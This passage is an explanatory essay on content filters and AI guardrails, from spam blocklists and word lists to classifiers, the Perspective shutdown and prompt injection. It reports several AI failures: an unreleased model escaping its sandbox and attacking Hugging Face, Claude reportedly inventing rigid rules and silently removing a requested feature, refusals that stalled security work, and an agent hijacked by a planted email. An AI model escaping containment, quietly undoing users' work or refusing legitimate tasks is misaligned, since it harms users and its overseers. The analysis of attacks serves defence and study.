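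AOL blocked Scunthorpe by accident and could have fixed the error without reducing protection. Anthropic deliberately blocked most biology as a safety margin, and each time it narrows that margin it has to consider whether a few more harmful requests will get through. A count of false positives combines accidental and deliberate blocks, although they call for different remedies. Better examples, or a test like LatchBio's with two programs, can expose accidental blocks, but people have to debate whether a safety margin is the right size.

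In practice, deliberate and accidental blocking overlap. Anthropic chose to block questions about viruses, but it had no evident reason to block the translation of Patro's program from one programming language to another. The classifier probably reacted to biological terms in the description. A wide margin makes such accidents more likely because the classifier is set to flag anything that resembles the subject. With a more precise classifier, the company needs less room for error and can narrow the margin.

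Filters accidentally block people whose ordinary writing resembles what the filters were built to stop, which may be because of a surname, a dialect or a profession. A safety margin, which deliberately blocks some harmless text to catch more harmful text, affects people who work close to a danger, many of whom are trying to reduce it. The margin mostly benefits strangers who will never know that a filter protected them. It may still be justified, but the people whose text it blocks did not choose it and usually have no say in its size.

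Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the harm of wrongful blocking much more for some users than for others. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of the gap. The switch makes no practical difference for a question about hay fever, but it matters to people who chose the stronger model because their work needed it. Those who can prove their identity and purpose may get verified access, though that has drawbacks of its own.

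Refusals also slow down security teams. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that each refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack. The example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. During a test with its guardrails removed, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, and the model refused. Staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, and the switch delayed their response.

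Bianco does not say how long the delay was or which commercial model refused. Hugging Face had unusual expertise in running open models, so another company might have lost more time. Bianco argues more broadly that attackers avoid such delays because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. That is less true of attackers who want the strongest commercial models, the group a margin on Fable 5 is aimed at, than of those content with open-weights models. Bianco advises security teams to keep another model ready and to record how often their models refuse, which would also produce figures that the providers have not published.

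Companies can lose business when they block too much. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce mistakes that annoy programmers, who are a large group of paying customers. The pressure is weaker when few people are affected, or when they use a free service and have no alternative. Commercial pressure may partly explain why Claude Code users got relief in September while professional biologists were still waiting, though the difference in danger is an obvious reason too.

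By late November 2026, users were complaining about obstruction that involved no classifier. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that several accused Claude of undermining their work. The accusation was easier to believe because people remembered Fable 5's hidden safeguard in June. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said the model had agreed to let customers filter matches by skin tone, then removed the feature without reporting it. Other users were uneasy that anyone was building such a feature.

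Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which the model makes a rule for itself during a long task and applies it too rigidly. Users can ask Claude to review and delete such rules. Arbus also disclosed that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, so that it was about as capable in those areas as the cheaper Opus 5.5.

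A count of fallbacks or interventions would probably miss both practices. When the company limits a skill in training, the model is worse at it for every user, whatever their purpose, and no classifier needs to act. A rule that the model invents affects one project, whose owner may discover it only by checking the work.

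## Who keeps the lists and rules, and what happens as they age

Anthropic took two months to rewrite the biology rules for Claude Fable 5, with paid staff and many complaints to guide them. Many filters get less attention and rely on lists that volunteers or outside companies maintain. Operators may not notice when those maintainers lose interest.

### How a mail server consults a blocklist

A mail server can see the numeric network address of a machine delivering email before any text arrives. Suppose the address is 192.0.2.99 and the server uses a blocklist with the made-up name list.example. The server reverses the four numbers, adds the list's name and looks up 99.2.0.192.list.example in the domain name system, as if it were looking for a website. If the list's keeper has published a record under that name, the sender is on the list, and the server can refuse the message or count the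 listing as one sign of spam. If no such name exists, the message goes on to the next check.

Volunteers, nonprofit groups and companies kept these lists. *Shades of Grey*, by Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian, describes how the keepers found spammers by setting up trap addresses like Hotmail's and listing any machine that sent mail to more than a set number of them.

The three researchers tested four well-known lists on about a million emails that passed through a large academic network over ten days in June 2008. They counted a message as spam if SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up points for suspicious features, gave it more than 5 points. Then they looked up its sender on each list.

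| List | Spam missed | Wanted mail from listed senders |
|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 98.4% | 0.2% |
| SORBS | 64.8% | 9.5% |
| SpamCop | 34.9% | 2.3% |
| Spamhaus | 36.3% | 0.6% |

Even a server that used SORBS, SpamCop and Spamhaus together would have missed about 21% of the spam. Most of the 67,442 outside machines whose spam escaped every list appeared for just a second, and only 100 sent this network 20 messages or more. A machine that sends so little may never write to enough trap addresses to get on a list.

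SORBS did badly on wanted mail partly because it had listed six of Google's mail servers. Gmail's web page did not reveal the sender's network address, so a list keeper could stop a spammer there only by listing a server that many honest people also used. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be why SORBS listed the servers, but they could not confirm it.

The error rates also depend on SpamAssassin, which made mistakes of its own. When the researchers raised its threshold from 5 points to 5.5, Spamhaus's false positive rate rose from 0.6% to 4%, because many messages from listed senders had scored between those two thresholds.

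Entries go out of date as well. Network addresses change hands, so a list may penalize a new owner for what the previous one sent. In *Detecting Gray in Black and White*, Rossow, Czerwinski and colleagues compared four blocklists in August 2009 with an anti-spam company's allowlist of 11,936 senders. On an average day, 750 of those senders, or 6.3%, were also on at least one blocklist. Some conflicts had no simple answer, since a legitimate server may forward its users' spam along with their other mail. The researchers tried to determine automatically which list was wrong, but concluded that a reliable answer required an expert who knew the senders.

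### The list that blocked everyone

The Open Relay Database (ORDB) listed mail servers that would forward a message from anyone to anyone, which made them useful to spammers. Volunteers ran it for five and a half years, and its users included Apple and Vodafone, according to Higgins's *Spam Service Shuttered*. By 2006 spammers had largely moved to botnets, and the list had stopped growing at about 225,000 entries. The volunteers, who had been busy with other things, closed it on December 18 that year and asked users to remove it from their servers' settings.

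Many mail servers kept sending lookups to the ORDB blocklist for 15 months after it shut down. They got no reply and accepted the mail, so nothing seemed wrong. On March 25, 2008, ORDB began reporting every address as listed, and every server that still relied on it started refusing all incoming mail. *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (Siles, 2008) warned the next day that many spam filters used ORDB by default. Some administrators may therefore never have chosen it.

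Siles did not know why ORDB had changed its answers. *Help, we're listed on ORDB!*, a post on a website about blocklists, explains that closed lists do this to stop the lookups they still receive. The rejection notice mentioned that ORDB had shut down in 2006, but it went to the senders, who could not fix the problem. The post advised them to telephone the recipient, whose server would have refused an email.

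An administrator could have caught both failures by regularly looking up one address that belonged on the list and one that did not. The first lookup would have found nothing after the closure in 2006, and the second would have found a listing in March 2008.

### A word list for picture searches

Shutterstock, a stock photo company, published a list of words that it keeps out of its search suggestions. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company admits that the choice of words is subjective and gives the question it used: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It invited the public to add more.

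Google researchers later used the list to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. They discarded any page that contained even one listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with and without this step. The step removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which was 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

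Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages into groups by subject. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also used a program to estimate the dialect of each page. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These percentages are rough because the program was trained on tweets and may have misclassified other pages full of slang or swearing as African American English.

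The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read 50 such pages and found that most contained the kind of material the list was meant to remove, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" contained nothing sexual or offensive. Nobody can appeal the removal of these harmless pages once a model has trained without them, and Dodge and colleagues expect such a model to work less well on text by and about the people affected. They recommended against using blocklists to build training collections.

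Developers kept using these lists. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes how IBM counted the listed words in each file of computer code and removed only files above a threshold, so one bad word was not enough to exclude a long file. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a blocklist of about 3.7 million adult web addresses that came from internet filters for schools. Fabrice Prigent updates that list two or three times a week, with help from automatic searches, so this collection of language-model training text depended partly on one person's work.

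### Words that stopped Copilot and ChatGPT

GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, launched in 2021 with a built-in list of words it would neither respond to nor suggest. GitHub stored the words as hashes, so users could not easily read them. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, studied the list that year. NYU's *Banned* reports that the list had 1,170 entries, including "Israel", "Palestine", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms. Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were meant to spare the company embarrassment rather than to protect users.

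In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a GitHub discussion, users complained that Copilot stopped working when their code contained the word "gender". One of them worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary categories of data.

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the name "David Mayer" ended their conversations with an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and listed three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

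Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first entry. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. He threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Twenty months later, ChatGPT still stopped at his name, whatever the user had asked. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

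OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company soon lifted that block. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names still caused errors. A block on a name also affects everyone who shares it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a David Mayer.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

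By 2026 developers were using classifiers and language models alongside the old lists. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared what these systems flag. They collected English sentences from web pages, choosing ones that mention gender or regional origin, and ran them through four filters for training text: the Shutterstock list, a list of slurs from Hatebase, and the classifiers Dolma and HateBERT. They also ran the sentences through three guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from academic research.

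At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences. The researchers also took 257,210 sentences from the same pages that no filter had flagged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two systems will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of sentences on which the two systems agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

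| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Shutterstock list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| Shutterstock list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Shutterstock list and Llama Guard | 0.25 |

Two of the guardrails agreed more closely with a word list for picture searches than with Llama Guard. They may not have learned anything from the list, since all of these systems react to sexual content. Llama Guard probably differs because its categories come from Meta's usage policy, which gives more weight to privacy and intellectual property.

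The filters missed subjects they weren't built to detect. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences that had passed all four filters. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy. But three quarters of MD-Judge's flags concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups, which most of the filters were meant to catch. Stranisci and colleagues report that the guardrails also often failed to flag private information and explicit hate speech.

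The guardrails also flagged sentences about some groups of people more often than others. Llama Guard flagged 38% of sentences about transgender people and 21.5% of those about cisgender people, and the other guardrails had similar gaps. These rates cover only sentences that a filter had already flagged. If more of the sentences about transgender people came from pornographic pages, part of the gap would reflect a real difference in content.

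Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged as training data. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages aren't false positive rates. The students were also judging training data, while guardrails normally judge requests and answers. An advertisement for cannabis sweets may be harmless for a model to learn from even if a company doesn't want its chatbot to write one. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, so their kappa was only 0.46.

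### The end of Perspective

Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Newspapers used it to moderate readers' comments. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew that AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic used it to check their models' output and clean their training data (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023).

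The service will close after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. The company stopped accepting requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

Users must therefore find a replacement and choose a new threshold for it. If a forum blocks comments that score above 0.8 on Perspective, the same threshold on another service may block far more or far fewer. Before the end of the year, the forum's staff can run both services on a sample of its own comments and read the ones where the two disagree. They should also check what their software does when Perspective stops responding. It could let every comment through, as mail servers did with email when ORDB stopped responding, or hold every comment back.

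Perspective's scores were changing long before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time because people invent new slurs. Customers could not stay on an older version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 changed the other way, and the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order in a published ranking of 37 language models. A developer who compared this year's score with last year's could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the language model.

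Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so researchers can still study it. Developers can also use the scores to compare a replacement with the original, but a replacement that matched every score would repeat Perspective's mistakes. In one of Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

Some forums have already switched to general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support site for the Discourse forum software, a user complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough to moderate a community. The reply was that this model was several versions out of date.

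### Rules written as sentences

Developers who use language models still have to maintain their rules, even though they can now describe what they want in ordinary sentences instead of lists. They can give a model these descriptions in several ways, and the steps for changing a rule differ with each.

| Method | Steps needed to change a rule |
|---|---|
| Blocklist | Edit the entries |
| Classifier trained from a constitution | Rewrite the constitution, generate new examples, retrain |
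| Model that reads a policy | Rewrite the policy |
| Model trained to use judgment | Revise the guidance, retrain |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weights models that read a policy each time they judge a text. An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from labelled examples, so a new rule requires new labels and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum can write a paragraph about posts on cheating and use it the same day. Llama Guard already took a written list of categories in 2023, but gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons about the policy before it answers, and the developer can read that reasoning.

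Safety reasoning of this kind is a good choice when a problem is new and few examples exist. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. On some of its recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. OpenAI therefore runs small classifiers first on subjects such as biology and applies the reasoning only to what they select. Those classifiers need labels and retraining like any others.

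The hardest published test gave a model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model passed 46.3% of the time and OpenAI's internal version 52.2%. A model can score this low even if it is usually right about each policy. If it judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

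OpenAI scored this test against a "golden set" of labels that it trusted. It had also trained the internal version by rewarding the model for matching human experts' judgments. Users of a policy-reading model don't have to label thousands of examples, but somebody still has to label enough to check whether the model applies the policy as its author intended. Reading the model's reasoning can't replace those labels, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning may not reflect the policy.

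Once a forum has downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, or change it without the forum's knowledge. This avoids two of the problems with Perspective. But the model won't learn slurs that people invent later. A moderator can add them to the policy one by one, and after a few years the policy may contain a word list.

OpenAI moved further from detailed rules on October 29, 2026, when it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) bases the guidance on five values, including honesty and care, and drops much of the detailed advice on style. The company reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, but it still sets firm boundaries.

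General values should age better than detailed instructions, because fewer of them depend on how people use chatbots this year. But they are harder to test, since anyone can check whether a model used a banned word, while even careful reviewers may disagree about whether an answer was caring. The company has to write realistic cases, decide what counts as a good answer and revisit those decisions as the model and its users change.

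### Old tests and the people who maintain them

A test labelled under an old rule can make a better filter look worse. Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled test requests, and a rule change makes 100 of the labels wrong. A filter that follows the new rule perfectly will score 90%, while one that still follows the old rule will score 100%. Unless someone corrects the labels, the company may keep the wrong filter. Anthropic faced this kind of relabelling when it rewrote its biology rules.

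Much of the upkeep falls to people with experience in trust and safety, the technology industry's name for protecting users from abuse. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) lists policy design, threat analysis and content moderation among trust and safety jobs, and notes that many of these resemble jobs in responsible AI. OpenAI worked on gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, an organization that develops open safety tools, and tested it with specialists at the chat service Discord.

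IFTAS, a group that supports volunteer moderators, still links to the Shutterstock word list, with a warning about unintended consequences. Microsoft banned the insulting nickname "Microslop" from its Copilot Discord server. Users soon got around the ban by replacing the "o" with a zero, and Microsoft began restricting access to the server, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word Microslop in its Copilot Discord server*.

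Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and govern their own replacement for Perspective, with a public record of every change. They argue that nobody built one because researchers get too little credit for maintaining shared tools, not because of any technical obstacle. A public replacement would also need steady funding, or it could end like ORDB, whose volunteers ran out of time. A company can pay people to maintain a tool, but its customers have no say in how long it does so.

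## What is new when the filtered system writes the text

When developers first needed guardrails for chatbots, they had Perspective and other tools built to moderate what people post. Inan and colleagues gave four reasons in 2023 why these tools fell short. They did not treat a user's words and an assistant's words as separate problems, each enforced one fixed policy, customers could not retrain them, and they used small models. The last three were limits of the products available at the time, and developers can now download a large model that applies whatever policy they write. Only the first problem is new, and it arises because the company that runs the filter also supplies the model that writes the text.

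People have since claimed several larger differences between guardrails and the older filters. Most of them have at least a partial precedent.

### Judging an answer that does not exist yet

An email filter checks a finished message. A guardrail on requests runs before the model answers, so it has to classify the request by what the user seems to want. A guardrail on answers may have to allow or block text when the model is only halfway through a sentence.

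Earlier filters also worked with incomplete evidence. The SNARE classifier assessed an email's sender before any of the text had arrived, but the text existed, and someone could later compare it with the filter's decision. When a guardrail refuses a request, there is no answer to check later. To find out whether the refusal was a mistake, the company has to run the request again without the guardrail and judge what the model writes. The model may write something different each time, so one harmless answer isn't enough to show that the refusal was wrong.

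The request alone can be poor evidence of whether the answer will be harmful. Meta's testers labelled the prompts and answers in Llama Guard's training data separately, and they marked 7,228 of the 13,997 prompts as safe but only 6,550 of the answers, so at least 678 safe prompts received a harmful answer. The prompts came from research on harmful conversations, so this must happen far less often in ordinary use.

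A company that supplies the model writing the text can also do more than pass or block it. Under Llama Guard's rules on suicide, an answer to a user who expresses an intent to self-harm must link to health resources, and even an entirely supportive answer is a violation without them. Google similarly requires bulk senders to include an unsubscribe link, but it can only penalize mail that lacks one. A chatbot company can train its model to include the resources. The closest precedent is a bad one, the early web filters that altered text by deleting "breast" from a search for breast cancer.

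### One answer, two purposes

Anthropic explains that a classifier has trouble telling beneficial biology from harmful biology, using the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. It adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Likewise, a doctor and a poisoner may ask the same question about an overdose and need the same answer.

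Email providers faced the same problem with advertisements and phishing, but they could ask recipients to label the messages. Hotmail's volunteers could do this correctly because they knew whether they had wanted each message.

Nobody in a chatbot conversation can provide that label reliably. The user knows what the answer is for but may lie about it, and any harm may happen months later, where the company can't see it. An expert who labels a biology question can judge how dangerous the answer would be if a malicious person had it, but can't tell whether the user is malicious. A classifier trained on such labels learns to recognize dangerous subjects regardless of who is asking, which is one reason Fable 5's biology safeguards stopped so many harmless questions.

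Sellers of dangerous goods dealt with this long before computers by checking the buyer, as a pharmacist does by asking for a prescription. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser safeguards for biology.

### What one miss can cost

A filter that misses millions of spam messages may still do less damage than one that misses a single request. The expected loss over a year is

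expected loss = attempts × miss rate × harm per miss

In the invented comparison below, the spam column has roughly Gmail's volume.

| | Spam | Requests for help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5 trillion | 1,000 |
| Miss rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Misses | 5 billion | 10 |
| Harm per miss | 1 cent | $10 million |
| Expected loss | $50 million | $100 million |

The $10 million is the expected harm per miss if each miss has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a disaster costing $1 trillion. Ten such misses then do twice as much expected damage as five billion missed spam messages. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected harm falls to $100,000 per miss and $1 million for all ten, a fiftieth of the loss from spam. The argument therefore depends on the chance that a miss leads to disaster, and because nobody knows that chance, a company can't use the formula to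 decide how strict to be.

A single phishing email that gets past a filter to the right employee can also empty a company's bank account. But in the weapons case the worst outcome is larger, and the company running the filter learns less before it happens. Spam does a little damage every day, so an email provider soon notices that its filter is failing. With the numbers in the table, a disaster would happen about once in 10,000 years, and in the years without one, a bad filter would look much like a good one.

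### How much help a model gives

Harm per miss includes only the harm that the model's answer adds. If the user could have found the same help in a library, a miss adds almost no harm.

Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning capabilities that person could not find anywhere else. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a large trial of earlier models, seems at first to suggest otherwise. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory to work on tasks that imitated the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety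 classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The models seem to have helped somewhat with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. On a harder task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

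So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The trial and Anthropic's statement are compatible because they concern different models and different people. The trial measured the average effect of mid-2025 models on beginners doing hands-on work. Anthropic was describing what a model released in June 2026 could do for a malicious actor, who might be a trained biologist or work for a government. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A trained biologist is also more likely to notice a wrong answer that a beginner would follow. Hong and colleagues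 warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Anthropic's statement relies on the company's internal assessments, and the announcement gives no figures from them. The trial is therefore better evidence, though about a narrower question.

Beginners gained much more from models on tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference to long written answers about virology. Laboratory work needs skills that are hard to learn from text, which for now protects against some misuse by beginners, but much less against misuse by people who already have those skills.

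### A reader that follows instructions

Email filters protect people, who can ignore a message that tells them to do something foolish, but an AI agent that reads the same message may follow the instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. Security engineers first compared it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

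David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that no such fix exists for language models. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, with no separate channel for commands. Developers can train it to give the recruiter's words more weight, which makes the attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

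OpenAI and Google, which both build agents, agree. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks later, compares prompt injection to online scams and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In a demonstration, OpenAI's testing system planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also says that engineers cannot solve the problem once and move on. Companies that sell agents have some interest in lowering expectations, but the National Cyber Security Centre, which reached the same view, does not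 sell them.

Long before chatbots, website owners were filling pages with text hidden from visitors to raise their position in search results. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* points out that the same hidden text and comments can now carry instructions to AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a site's owner or anyone who contributes to the site can plant such text.

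Google looked for real cases in an archive of monthly web snapshots, each covering 2 to 3 billion pages. A search for phrases typical of these attacks found mostly harmless pages, such as research papers and security lessons that quoted those phrases. Phrase matching alone can't distinguish an attack from a lesson that quotes one, much as AOL's filter couldn't distinguish an obscenity from the place name Scunthorpe. Google therefore used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fit the page it appeared on, and people checked the results.

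Many of the remaining cases were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others were a new form of search spam meant to make assistants recommend one business over its rivals. A marketing tool had apparently generated some of this spam automatically. Google found only a few attempts to steal data or delete files, and they looked like crude experiments. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the totals, and the archive leaves out most social media.

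Promoters can influence a chatbot without giving it any instructions. *All you need to poison an LLM is 13 words*, a commentary on reporting by 404 Media, describes people writing ordinary-looking forum posts about a product so that AI systems will repeat them. A filter that looks for commands would not flag these posts.

The search engines' experience therefore carries over well to hidden text meant to promote something, but less well when the target is an agent that can take actions. Hidden words could make a search engine rank a page too high, while they might make an agent send someone's tax documents to a stranger.

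The old remedy of reducing what a spammer can gain still applies. Many blogs use a code to ask search engines not to count links in readers' comments, so a spam link does little for a site's ranking. David C recommends a similar rule for agents, that a model processing material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't open the user's private files. But it also couldn't do some of the things people want it for, such as finding the document that an honest stranger has asked about.

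David C warns against relying on blocklists of known attack phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C also fears that companies are adding language models to their products the way websites once added databases, widely and without protection. Programmers learned of SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after unprotected databases had spread across the web.

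### One company sees every request

No one could watch all the world's email, and a spammer blocked by Hotmail could try thousands of smaller providers. But the company that runs a closed chatbot receives every request to it.

Social networks had this advantage first. In *The Future of Comments is Lies, I Guess*, the programmer Kyle Kingsbury (2025) lists the signals they use besides the text, such as the reputation of a network address, the characteristics of a device and statistical links between accounts. Kingsbury, who has fought spam since about 2004, does not know how to adapt these methods to email or blogs, where no single company sees everything.

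Developers can now inspect the internal workings of the system that writes the text, which email providers could not do with spammers. Anthropic's linear probe uses the activations of the model that is writing the answer. OpenAI uses similar access to look for weaknesses before attackers find them. It trained a language model to write prompt injections against Atlas. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model then receives the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. It can revise the attack several times before settling on a final version.

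An outside attacker who sees only the agent's actions has much less to learn from. OpenAI reports that its system found strategies that neither its human testers nor outside reports had described. OpenAI gives no success rates, so the size of its lead over attackers is unknown, and an attacker could still find a different kind of weakness before OpenAI does.

David C expects attackers to need several tries and advises companies to record an agent's failed attempts to use its tools, since these may be an early sign of an attack. But a company sees only its own service, so it can miss someone who breaks a harmful task into permitted parts and takes each part to a different provider.

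### When anyone can download the model

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up these advantages. It no longer sees the requests, and users can remove any filter that came with the model. Publishing the weights also makes the guardrails on closed models less effective, because someone refused by a closed model can take the request to the open one.

How much this matters depends on how far downloadable (open-weights) models are behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score on an index that combines many tests and found when a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The best American open-weights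 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. The private tests may be a better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

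Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5. Less than five months after Anthropic released Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked, anyone could download a model that was more capable overall. That model may still be worse at biology, because a model can score higher overall and be weaker in one subject. But if dangerous skills follow the overall score, guardrails on a closed model protect people for only several months. Those months may still be valuable if others use them to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model could find.

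The maker of an open-weights model can limit what the model learns before releasing the weights. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to attack computer systems, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut data about hacking before the release. A user can't prompt a model to reveal what it never learned, though someone with the right data and enough computing power could presumably add that knowledge with further training.

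Size is another obstacle. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is far too large for a home computer. A criminal group could rent larger machines, but the rental company could then identify the group.

### Spam that need not repeat itself

Spammers varied their messages long before language models existed, but they did it by adding random words and altering images, and readers still saw the same advertisement surrounded by nonsense. A language model can write each recipient a different message that makes sense.

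In an early test, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, to rewrite spam that SpamAssassin had caught, then ran the rewritten emails through the filter again. They did this once with the original headers, the lines that record where a message came from and how it travelled, and once with only a few basic headers.

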